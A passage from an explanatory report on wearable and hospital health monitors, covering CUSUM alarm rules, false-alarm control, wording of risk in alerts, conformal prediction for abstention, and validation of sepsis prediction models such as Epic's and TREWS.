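The persistence rules above count results as regular or irregular and ignore how abnormal each one is. Sequential detection updates a running total of the evidence after every reading and raises an alarm once the total is high enough. A widely used version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h

Here xₜ is how far the latest reading is above normal, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary). Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary variation from building up. Developers usually set k to half the smallest rise they want to detect. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise months of low readings would delay the alarm when the person became ill.

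In the example below, a wearer's resting pulse is normally 60 with a standard deviation of 2, k is 0.5 and h is 4.

| Day | Resting pulse | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 59 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 63 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 62 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 62 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 63 | 1.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

None of these readings is unusual by itself. A monitor that required a single reading of at least 66 beats, three standard deviations above normal, would not have raised an alarm.

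The average run length is the average number of checks before an alarm. It should be long in healthy people, for whom every alarm is false, and short after a real change, when it measures the delay in detecting it. The next table gives both averages for one check a day, with k still at 0.5, assuming that readings are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Average run length in healthy people | Average delay after a rise of one standard deviation | Healthy wearers with a false alarm within a year |
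|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 340 days | 8 days | 66% |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 930 days | 10 days | 32% |
| CUSUM, h = 7 | 7,000 days | 14 days | 5% |
| One reading three standard deviations above normal | 740 days | 44 days | 39% |

Raising h from 5 to 7 adds about four days of delay and makes false alarms more than seven times rarer, which is well worth the delay for a slow illness. About a third of healthy wearers would get a false alarm in the first year even with the average run length of 930 days shown in the table, which a buyer might take to mean that false alarms begin in the third year.

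For large, sudden changes, the single-reading rule is faster. It takes about one day on average to detect a jump of four standard deviations, while CUSUM with h at 5 takes about two. A monitor can use both rules, but their false alarms add up. False alarms will also be more frequent in practice than in the table, which doesn't account for a cold or a run of bad nights raising the pulse for a week. A developer should therefore measure the run length on long recordings from healthy people before trusting the formula.

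### Comparing people with their own normal

CUSUM needs a normal value to compare readings with. Apple's hypertension feature uses the same threshold for everyone and needs no calibration. A personal baseline, such as the wearer's average over the past month, can prevent the repeated false alarms that a shared threshold causes. A resting pulse of 75 is ordinary for many people but would be a large change for someone whose pulse is usually 52.

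In the first weeks, the monitor has little data to set a personal baseline with. If the wearer is already ill at the start, the baseline will include the illness. A personal baseline would therefore be a poor way to find chronic high blood pressure, which many wearers will have had for years before buying the watch.

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can also come to treat a slow illness as normal. If a person's resting pulse rises by one beat per minute each month, it goes from 60 to 72 in a year. But a baseline averaged over the previous 30 days lags by about two weeks, so the rise puts the pulse only about half a beat above it.

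A developer can guard against this by also keeping a fixed baseline from the first few months and comparing new readings with both baselines. The software can stop updating the moving baseline while CUSUM is high, and a fixed outer limit can catch values that are worrying in anyone. The fixed baseline goes out of date when a person gets fitter, becomes pregnant or starts a drug that slows the heart, so wearers or their doctors need a way to reset it. The software should keep the old values so that a doctor can still see a long decline.

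### Confirming the alarm with a second test

A second test can remove most false alarms if its errors have different causes from the first test's. In the earlier example, 10,000 wearers received 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. If everyone with an alarm took a second test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors were independent of the first test's, 81 true alarms and about 25 false ones would remain. The share of alarms that are right would rise from 15% to 77%, but the second test would miss nine more cases and add some delay.

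The seven days of cuff readings that follow Apple's hypertension notification work well as a second test, because a cuff measures blood pressure itself and the condition will still be there a week later. Atrial fibrillation is harder to confirm. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity instead of the pulse, but the same ectopic beats can still cause false positives. When Apple tested the watch's ECG app on people with frequent ectopic beats, about a quarter of the recordings that the app could classify were labelled atrial fibrillation. An episode can also end before the second test, as probably happened with some people in the Fitbit study. Participants started wearing the patch a median of 19 days after their notification, and it detected atrial fibrillation in only 32% of them.

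Raising an alarm only when two monitors both detect a problem is stricter than acting on either one. In the MIPACT study, participants had an Apple Watch and a blood pressure cuff, both of which could detect an irregular heartbeat. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* reports that 71 of the 86 people with a notification got it only from the cuff, and three got one from both devices. Five people had atrial fibrillation. Requiring a notification from both devices would have removed nearly all the alarms but missed at least two of the five.

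### AI filters for implanted heart monitors

Implanted heart monitors produce so many false alarms that manufacturers have added AI models to filter them. *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* cites false-positive rates of 46% to 86% over one month, depending on why patients had the monitor. Medtronic's filter, AccuRhythm AI, checks recordings the implant has labelled as atrial fibrillation or a pause, and hides the ones it classifies as false.

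*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) reports 58.5% fewer non-actionable alarms among patients with the filter, using data from 140 American clinics. Two of its authors work for Medtronic. The study also compared different implants, some from other manufacturers, and the reduction was only 50% compared with Medtronic's other models.

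A Scottish study with no Medtronic employees among its authors followed the same 445 patients before and after four hospitals switched the filter on. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026) report that the filter removed 1,007 of 3,516 alarms, or 29%. The share of useless alarms removed must be higher, but how much staff have to read depends on the total.

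The Scottish staff also viewed 41% fewer alarms than in the year before, but this figure is less reliable. The researchers report 12 months of data from after the hospitals switched the filter on in May 2025, but the paper appeared in April 2026, less than a year later. If the second period was about ten months long, its shorter length alone would explain the part of the fall that was not due to the filter. The researchers had no control group and did not check whether the filter had hidden any real events.

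Other evidence on safety is encouraging but limited. *Veterans health administration national cardiac device surveillance program* reports that the American veterans' health service tried monitors that combined such filters with remote reprogramming and judged the monitoring safe. *Implantable cardiac monitors* reports that a filter from another manufacturer, Biotronik, classified 42.8% of recordings as false, with an estimated 2.6% loss of sensitivity. Katapadi and colleagues note that Biotronik's software labels those recordings but leaves them visible. This saves less time than hiding them, but staff can still find events the filter misclassified.

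A third filtering stage is likely to add less than the second. Implicity tested its own filter on recordings from several manufacturers' implants. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology reports that the filter's specificity was 75.6% for implants without a built-in AI filter and 61.6% for implants with one. The built-in filter had probably already removed the easy errors. Each stage can also discard real events. Three filters that each keep 97% of real events would together keep about 91% if their errors were independent.

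Because false alarms recur in the same patients, some of the work of controlling them is better done patient by patient. In the Scottish study, 7% of patients produced more than 90% of the alarms. Each month, the veterans' programme checks for patients with more than seven transmissions in 30 days and adjusts their settings if alarms are the cause.

### Monitoring many conditions at once

Each condition that a monitor checks for adds its own false alarms. One daily check with 99.9% specificity gives 31% of healthy wearers a false alarm within a year. Ten such checks for ten conditions would give 97% of them at least one if errors were independent. The real share is lower because errors for different conditions overlap. In the cancer study, which tracked nine symptoms and limited alarms for each to 10% of treatments, independent alarms would have affected 61% of treatments, but the actual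 figure was 35.7%.

A developer who wants no more than 5% of healthy wearers to get a false alarm in a year can divide that 5% among the conditions. With ten conditions and equal shares, each gets 0.5%, and the total stays at or below 5% however much the false alarms overlap. But each condition then needs a stricter threshold than it would if it were the only one monitored, so adding a tenth condition makes the monitor miss more cases of the other nine. Equal shares are rarely the best choice, and a condition should get a larger share if treating it early does a lot of good.

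Most false alarms can come from conditions other than the one a patient is being monitored for. Nearly all the patients in the Scottish study had a monitor because of unexplained fainting, for which a pause in the heartbeat is an important finding. Yet 887 of the 1,007 alarms that the filter removed were for atrial fibrillation. Among the patients with an unexplained stroke, for whom atrial fibrillation was the main concern, the monitors sent 8,366 alarms for pauses. Some of these pauses were short and caused no symptoms, and others were recorded because the device had failed to detect a heartbeat.

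Atrial fibrillation can still matter in a patient who faints, so switching off its alarms completely may be unwise. A clinic could instead set the monitor to raise an alarm only when an episode lasts an hour or more. Wasserlauf and colleagues cite studies in which implanted monitors were wrong more often about shorter episodes, and treatment also has the least proven benefit for short episodes.

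## Wording the alarm and stating its uncertainty

Filters and repeat checks reduce false alarms, but many of the remaining alarms are still wrong, and the person who gets one can't tell whether theirs is. To help them act sensibly anyway, the message needs to convey what the monitor detected, how likely the finding is to be right for them, what to do, how soon, and what would make it urgent.

The likelihood stated in an alarm has to fit the person receiving it. When Apple's hypertension feature notifies someone under 30, the chance that they have hypertension is about 47%, and for someone aged 60 or over it is about 81%. A single average figure would mislead both. The phone usually has the wearer's age on record, so the alarm can give the figure for their age group.

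The message also has to make clear which group the number describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, warns against sentences such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leave out who is at risk. The number in an alarm should describe people like the wearer who get the same message. Readers can easily confuse this group with people who have the condition. Most people with the condition may get an alarm even when most alarms are false.

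### Numbers or words

Natural frequencies express risk as counts of people and include the base rate. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave 329 German medical and psychology students a problem in this form: ten of 1,000 people have a virus, and a test is positive for eight of those ten and for 95 of the other 990. The students had to work out how many of the people who tested positive were infected. The answer is 8 out of 103, and 36% got it right. When the same students saw the problem as odds and likelihood ratios, 22% solved it. With two positive tests in a row, only 5% succeeded with natural frequencies and 11% with odds.

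Natural frequencies also work better than conditional probabilities such as "80% of infected people test positive". *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) found this on average across 90 comparisons from 30 papers. But Schulz and colleagues cite a later report of that analysis in which 76% of participants still got the answer wrong. A developer should therefore do the calculation and give the wearer only the result, such as "about 15 of every 100 people who get this message have the condition".

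Once the calculation is done, the choice between "15 of 100" and "15%" matters less. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports a small randomised trial of fact boxes in which most people understood every format. People with less education remembered the exact figures less well than others when they saw percentages, but not when they saw natural frequencies ("15 of 100"). This is a modest reason to prefer natural frequencies.

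Stating every risk as a number out of 100 is a reasonable compromise between conflicting findings. Among cancer patients, 61–65% understood frequencies with small totals, such as 1 in 5, while 36% understood those with large totals (*Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*). But Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) advise against "1 in X" because it makes risks seem larger. Their review of 1,119 findings from 316 papers, *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, found strong support for using the same total throughout and for icon arrays, pictures in which, for example, 15 of 100 small figures are coloured.

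Words alone are a poor way to state uncertainty. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies, many of which asked members of the public what percentage a word meant to them.

| Word | Average interpretation | Lowest and highest average in any sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% and 21% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% and 27% |
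| Possible | 43% | 37% and 62% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% and 94% |

Individuals differed far more than these averages. Some took "rare" to mean 0% and others 80%.

The Japanese home ECG device described earlier notified people of "possible" atrial fibrillation, and doctors confirmed it in 13% of them. If those people understood "possible" as the participants in these studies did, they thought the condition was about three times as likely as it was. Choosing another word wouldn't help, because the closest match in the table for a 15% chance is "unlikely", and few people would respond to an alarm about an unlikely condition.

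Stating the risk as a number corrects much of the exaggeration. Among 120 people taking statins, those told that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those given the equivalent number, according to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*. In an experiment on cancer treatment, people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who saw words and numbers together, especially when the risk was low (*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*). Most people preferred numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found on whether people like to be given numbers, although doctors sometimes avoid them because they think patients dislike them.

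Most of this evidence comes from people reading about side effects or hypothetical diseases. Someone whose watch buzzes at night may take in less, so a developer should test the wording on people who have just received a real alarm.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

An alarm involves two uncertainties. The first is whether this wearer has the condition, which "15 of 100" already expresses. The second is whether 15 is the right number, since the true figure might be 10 or 20.

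*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested how admitting the second kind of uncertainty affects trust. In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the number, another also saw a minimum and a maximum, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the number alone and 4.31 with the range, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 3.51 with the vague sentence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports the same pattern in later experiments and advises against general statements that there is "some uncertainty".

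A range such as "between 10 and 20 of 100" is therefore unlikely to reduce trust in a monitor much, while a disclaimer such as "results may not be accurate" probably will, and it gives the wearer no useful information. But these experiments used news statistics and measured trust, not whether people acted. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty about health risks needs more research.

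Telling wearers the true chance that an alarm is right may well make them less likely to act. A wearer who learns that the chance is 15% has less reason to respond than one who believes it is 43%. If the next step is free and takes 30 seconds, a 15% chance is still reason enough to take it. A developer can measure the effect of the wording by randomly assigning wearers to different versions and counting how many complete the next step.

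### Poor signals, intermediate risks and unfamiliar patients

Monitors can be uncertain for different reasons, and a single label such as "inconclusive" hides what the recipient should do.

If the signal is poor, the message should say that there is no reading and how to get one, for example by tightening the strap. A low risk score would be misleading. When much of a patient's data is missing, a model may give a low score that creates a false sense of confidence (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*).

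If the signal is good but the risk is intermediate, the best response is a simple confirming test. In the MIPACT study, researchers asked people with an irregular rhythm notification to record six ECGs on the watch, and sent a seven-day monitor only to those whose recordings were abnormal or unclear. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* reports that most of those who sent in a recording had a normal rhythm and avoided the longer test.

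Software can do some of this checking in hospitals. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes an addition to COMPOSER, the sepsis monitor that Shashikumar and colleagues built. When a patient's score falls in a range where alarms are rarely correct, a language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as a blood clot in the lung.

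If a patient is unlike those in the training data, the score itself may be meaningless. The monitor should then give no score and refer the patient to a person, but such patients are hard to recognise.

### Conformal prediction as a way to abstain

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, and the monitor can abstain when that set doesn't contain exactly one answer. For example, if a model gives each ECG recording a probability of atrial fibrillation and a probability of normal rhythm, the monitor can abstain when the set contains both rhythms or neither. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual method.

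1. Collect 99 recordings that the model did not see in training, and have a cardiologist label them.
2. Give each recording an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. With n recordings and an error rate of α, it is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
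4. For each new recording, keep every label whose error score would be at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, that means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

If a recording has a 90% probability of atrial fibrillation, the monitor keeps only that label. At 60%, it keeps both labels, so it abstains and asks for another recording. When the cutoff is below 0.5, it keeps neither label for some recordings, which is also a reason to abstain.

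The method guarantees that the set will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. If the new recording comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model's sets will more often contain both labels.

The guarantee is an average over all wearers, which matters when a condition is rare. If 100 of 10,000 wearers have atrial fibrillation, the sets could be wrong for all 100 and still be right for 99% of wearers. A developer can prevent this by calculating separate cutoffs for people with and without the condition. Even then, the guarantee does not cover what share of alarms are correct. With an error rate of 5% in each group, the sets could wrongly exclude normal rhythm for 495 of the 9,900 healthy wearers, producing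 as many false alarms as in the original example.

The guarantee also fails when the patient population changes, because a new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested five models of chronic kidney disease whose prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The sets did so 80–98% of the time for patients from the same Indian hospital as the training data, but only 21–25% of the time for 97 patients from a Boston hospital. This was a harsh test, because the disease was much rarer in Boston and seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so Eniolade replaced them with typical values from the Indian data.

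Abstaining would have prevented only some of these errors. One model's sets were empty for about half of the Boston patients, compared with 3% of the Indian ones, so a monitor using it would have abstained far more often for the Boston patients. But another model gave a single answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them. The same percentage had the disease, so the model probably labelled all 97 as ill.

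Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, found a similar weakness in software that classifies brain recordings. On the harder of two tasks, every version of the method fell well short of its target for patients it had not seen before. The standard version also missed its target when the researchers divided the recordings at random, reaching only 53% instead of 80%. In theory, it should have met the target under a random division, so some of the shortfall may come from how they applied the method or measured the result.

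COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to check whether a new patient resembles past patients. It stores one set of examples from patients with sepsis and another from patients without it. Each hour, it measures how much the new patient's data differ from each set, then calculates the share of examples in that set that are at least as unusual. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score.

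In data from two American health systems, COMPOSER abstained on 14–25% of hourly checks. In intensive care, it abstained about twice as often in hours when sepsis was not approaching as in hours when it was. It typically abstained on every relevant hour for only about 1% of patients with sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues also report 78–86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network at the second health system. That comparison is doubtful, because in intensive care they give almost the same positive predictive value for both models (24.3% and 23.0%). With nearly seven times as many false alarms, the simpler model would need more than six times as many true alarms to reach that value, which is impossible because COMPOSER already catches most cases.

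They also concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result. They suggest sorting these results by cause so that staff could, for instance, order any missing laboratory tests. Without such guidance, a busy nurse may well treat "indeterminate" as "low risk".

### What to tell people when there is no alarm

People can easily mistake a monitor's silence for good health, and some patients have told their doctors that their watch would have warned them if something were wrong. A warning during setup is unlikely to prevent this, because the wearer may read it months before it matters. A regular summary can repeat the warning and show whether the monitor found nothing or couldn't check.

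For a 62-year-old using Apple's hypertension feature, the summary could read: "Have your blood pressure measured with a cuff this year. Your watch found no sign of high blood pressure this month, but about 34 of every 100 people your age who get this result have high blood pressure." The cuff check comes first because some people will read only one sentence. If the watch collected too little data, the summary should instead give the number of days the watch checked.

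We have no equally good number for atrial fibrillation because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, watches' sensitivity in different populations is unknown. The summary can still describe the gap concretely, for example by stating that the watch checks the pulse only occasionally, while the wearer is still, and can miss an episode lasting an hour. *Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* argues that users should also learn about missed cases, false alarms and possible follow-up tests before they agree to monitoring.

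### What makes clinicians act on an alarm

Clinicians can examine the patient, so they need a message that helps them check the alarm quickly. The most useful account is *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), for which Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at an American hospital that used TREWS, a machine learning system that warns of sepsis.

Doctors wanted to confirm an alarm by looking at the patient, which they couldn't do if it came before any visible sign. After hearing this, the developers made TREWS wait for evidence that an organ was failing. This gives up some warning time, but an earlier alarm doesn't help if doctors dismiss it. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence and seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alarm. To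 provide the second, a hospital could regularly show staff what happened to patients whose alarms they dismissed.

TREWS also asks doctors to confirm the sepsis, dismiss the alarm or pause it until they know more. The hospital's previous alarm kept returning after doctors ruled sepsis out, and one doctor called it "irritating". Across five hospitals, clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of TREWS alarms, 73% of them within three hours. Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6–45% for most other systems. Their affiliations include Bayesian Health, the company that developed TREWS with Johns Hopkins. They warn that the welcome TREWS received may not be typical.

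The value of giving reasons is disputed. TREWS lists the measurements behind each alarm and stars those that raised the risk most. In Smith's article for the American Medical Association, *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, an adviser to the association says the developers believe clinicians adopted TREWS because it showed them these factors. The interviews with clinicians give this only limited support. They said understanding the model's reasoning in a particular case wouldn't change their decision, and few had time to explore the details. They relied more on their own experience with the system, colleagues' recommendations and published studies.

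Neither account settles the question, because nobody compared TREWS with and without the stars. A short list of abnormal values probably helps by showing a doctor what to check, even if it doesn't explain the model. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, staff at other hospitals cited opaque algorithms as a reason for distrust, but they also valued alarms that came with a specific action.

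The display can be simple. The developers of Sepsis Watch, another hospital system, replaced a continuous risk score with three colours for low, medium and high risk (*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*). Specialist nurses watch the display and pass their assessment to the emergency doctors.

### AI assistants that explain the alarm

A wearer may also ask an AI assistant what an alarm means. The assistant can interpret the alarm more accurately by asking for information the monitor lacks. For example, someone with a hypertension notification may have had a week of normal cuff readings, and someone with an irregular pulse may already know that they have frequent ectopic beats. But a fluent explanation can also make the alarm seem more serious than it is by dwelling on strokes, or lead the wearer to dismiss a real problem.

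The best evidence on how well assistants judge urgency comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi, Hugo and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variations, producing 960 answers (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). Three doctors had independently decided how urgent each case was. The assistant did well on moderately urgent cases, but it recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases and not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies (AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*). It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke.

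In a case of early respiratory failure, the assistant described the danger correctly but then advised the patient to wait, according to Digital Health Insights. Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If 10% of answers would otherwise have been less urgent, that would raise the share to about 57%.

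This is worrying for watch alarms, because a wearer who feels well will say so. In the EQUAL trial, 57% of the atrial fibrillation cases in the watch group caused no symptoms, so feeling well is weak evidence that the alarm is false.

The test used written cases, not wearable data, and newer models may do better. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that real-world triage will be the decisive test, and he thinks clinicians still have the advantage there. A company that adds an assistant to its monitor should test the two together, using real alarms and wearers who exaggerate or play down their symptoms, and should score the advice separately from the explanation. Until the assistant passes, the alarm's instructions and list of emergency symptoms should stay on the screen, and the assistant should not be able to make them less urgent.

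### Two messages for the same finding

Suppose a watch detects an irregular pulse, and 15% of similar wearers who get this alarm have atrial fibrillation. A weak message might read:

> **Warning: possible atrial fibrillation detected.** Atrial fibrillation can cause a stroke. This result may not be accurate. Please consult a doctor.

Many readers would put the chance far above 15%. The message mentions a stroke without giving a deadline, so one wearer may go to an emergency department that night and another may do nothing. The vague disclaimer may cost trust without helping either of them. A better message would be:

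> **Your pulse was irregular this afternoon. Please record an ECG now.**
>
> Of every 100 people your age who get this message, about 15 have atrial fibrillation and about 85 do not. Atrial fibrillation is a heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke if untreated.
>
> Sit still and record a 30-second ECG on your watch, then five more over the next three days. If any of them shows atrial fibrillation or is unclear, contact your doctor this week. If all six are normal, mention this message at your next appointment, because atrial fibrillation can come and go.
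>
> **Call an ambulance now** if you have chest pain, faint, struggle to breathe, or notice a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech.

The better message is too long for a watch face, so the watch can show the first line and the emergency symptoms, and the phone can show the rest. Clinicians should set the deadlines, and the developer should replace the 15 with the figure for the wearer's age group.

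## Testing accuracy before the monitor goes live

A message such as "about 15 of every 100 people who get this alarm have the condition" is only as reliable as the study that produced the figure. Developers can test accuracy in three steps. Each step costs more than the last but can expose failures that earlier steps miss.

### Held-out data, other sites and a silent trial

The easiest test uses held-out data, records the developer set aside before training. It shows whether the model has memorised its examples or learned something that holds for new people. The developer has to split the records by person, because a model trained on somebody's pulse from Monday may do well on Tuesday's data by recognising that person. Holding out a later period is also better than holding out a random sample, because the monitor will be used on data recorded after its training data.

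Held-out data from one hospital still reflect that hospital's practices, such as how often nurses take blood pressure and which tests doctors order. Testing at other hospitals shows whether the model depends on those practices. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, a sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. An alarm threshold that suits one hospital may also not suit another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at one of four American health systems and 37 at another. A shared threshold of 25 would have missed more than 40% of cases at the first and less than 40% at the second.

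In a silent trial, the monitor runs on live data while its alarms stay hidden. Live data is messier than stored records, so the trial can reveal problems that a test on stored records would miss. For example, a blood result stamped 9:00 may not have reached the record until 10:30, but a test on stored data would let the model use it at 9:00. A silent trial also shows how many alarms each shift would get before anyone has to answer them.

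Hiding the alarms also stops them from changing the outcome they are meant to predict. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the alarms were not hidden, because the hospitals relied on them for patient care. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics. If an alarm prompted a doctor to order both, the alarm could count as correct even if the patient had no infection. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new model went live, which suggests the effect was small.

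### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

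*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) in 38,455 hospitalisations. The model raised alarms in 18% of them but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alarm involved sepsis, and most of those patients with sepsis had already received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged 183 who had not, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alarm.

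Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also have missed even more than 67% of the cases.

The definition of sepsis probably explains more of the gap. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis, and one of the Michigan researchers accepted that its analysis was not wrong by that definition, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But a billing code does not record the hour sepsis began, so a score that rises after treatment has started can count as a successful prediction.

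### How a model learns from doctors' suspicions

The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score went up, and the monitor warned the doctor about a patient they were already treating.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

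| Predictions included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all hospitalisations, so staff learned nothing from an alarm in the last row of the table. Such orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis in 84.8% of the cases.

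The 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's accuracy. The model scored each patient every 20 minutes, and Kamran and colleagues compared patients by their highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition after five hours, which allowed about 15 scores. The others stayed for a median of 86 hours, which allowed about 260 scores and so more chances of a high one. The model also had less information early in a stay.

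Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not be enough, because the first sign of suspicion was most often an order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they are worried about sepsis. A model can learn from the order alone. Developers should repeat the test in the last row of the table for any monitor that reads clinical orders.

### Scoring a stream of predictions

A monitor that updates its score every few minutes can seem accurate or inaccurate depending on what the researchers count. Suppose a monitor scores a patient every hour from hour 1 to hour 19, and sepsis begins at hour 20. The score is above the threshold at hours 3 and 4 and from hour 15 to hour 18. The researchers call a high score correct if sepsis follows within 12 hours.

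| What they count | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Every time point | 33% (4 of the 12 scores in the last 12 hours were high) | 2 of the 6 high scores |
| The patient | 100% (the patient had a high score before sepsis) | None |
| The event, with each run of high scores as one alarm | 100%, with five hours of warning | 1 of the 2 alarms |

Scoring by time point counts the lack of an alarm at hour 10 as an error, even though the alarm at hour 15 may have been early enough. Scoring by patient leaves out the false alarm at hour 3. Scoring by event is closest to what staff experience, because they get two alarms, one of them useful.

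The developer should set the rules for event-level scoring before seeing any results. These rules include how long before an event an alarm can come and still count, how much warning staff need, and how long the score must stay low before a new rise counts as a new alarm. If alarms had counted up to 24 hours before an event instead of 12, the alarm at hour 3 would have been correct.

### A high area under the curve with few useful alarms

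In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 20 develop sepsis. A monitor sorts all the patients by each one's highest score and raises an alarm for everyone in the top group.

| Highest score | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| High (alarm) | 16 | 98 |
| Medium | 3 | 196 |
| Low | 1 | 686 |

The area under the ROC curve is 0.90, counting ties as half, which most buyers would consider excellent. But only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are right. Suppose six of those 16 came after a doctor had started antibiotics, and five came less than an hour before. Then only five of the 114 alarms gave staff useful time. The area under the curve would be the same if all 16 had come ten hours early, because it measures only how well the scores rank patients.

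### What later tests of the revised Epic model found

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the original. Three large tests appeared in 2026. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial in nine Massachusetts hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) uses silent data from three hospitals in the Tufts system around Boston to test a version that had no local training.

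| Study | Area under the curve, per patient | Area under the curve, per time point | Sensitivity, per patient | Patients with an alarm who had sepsis | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% | 1.9–10.3 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.84 | 82% | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62 | 62% | 14.5% | 2 hours |

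The 10.3 hours is doubtful, because the paper also prints the same figure, with the same spread, as the time from arrival to sepsis.

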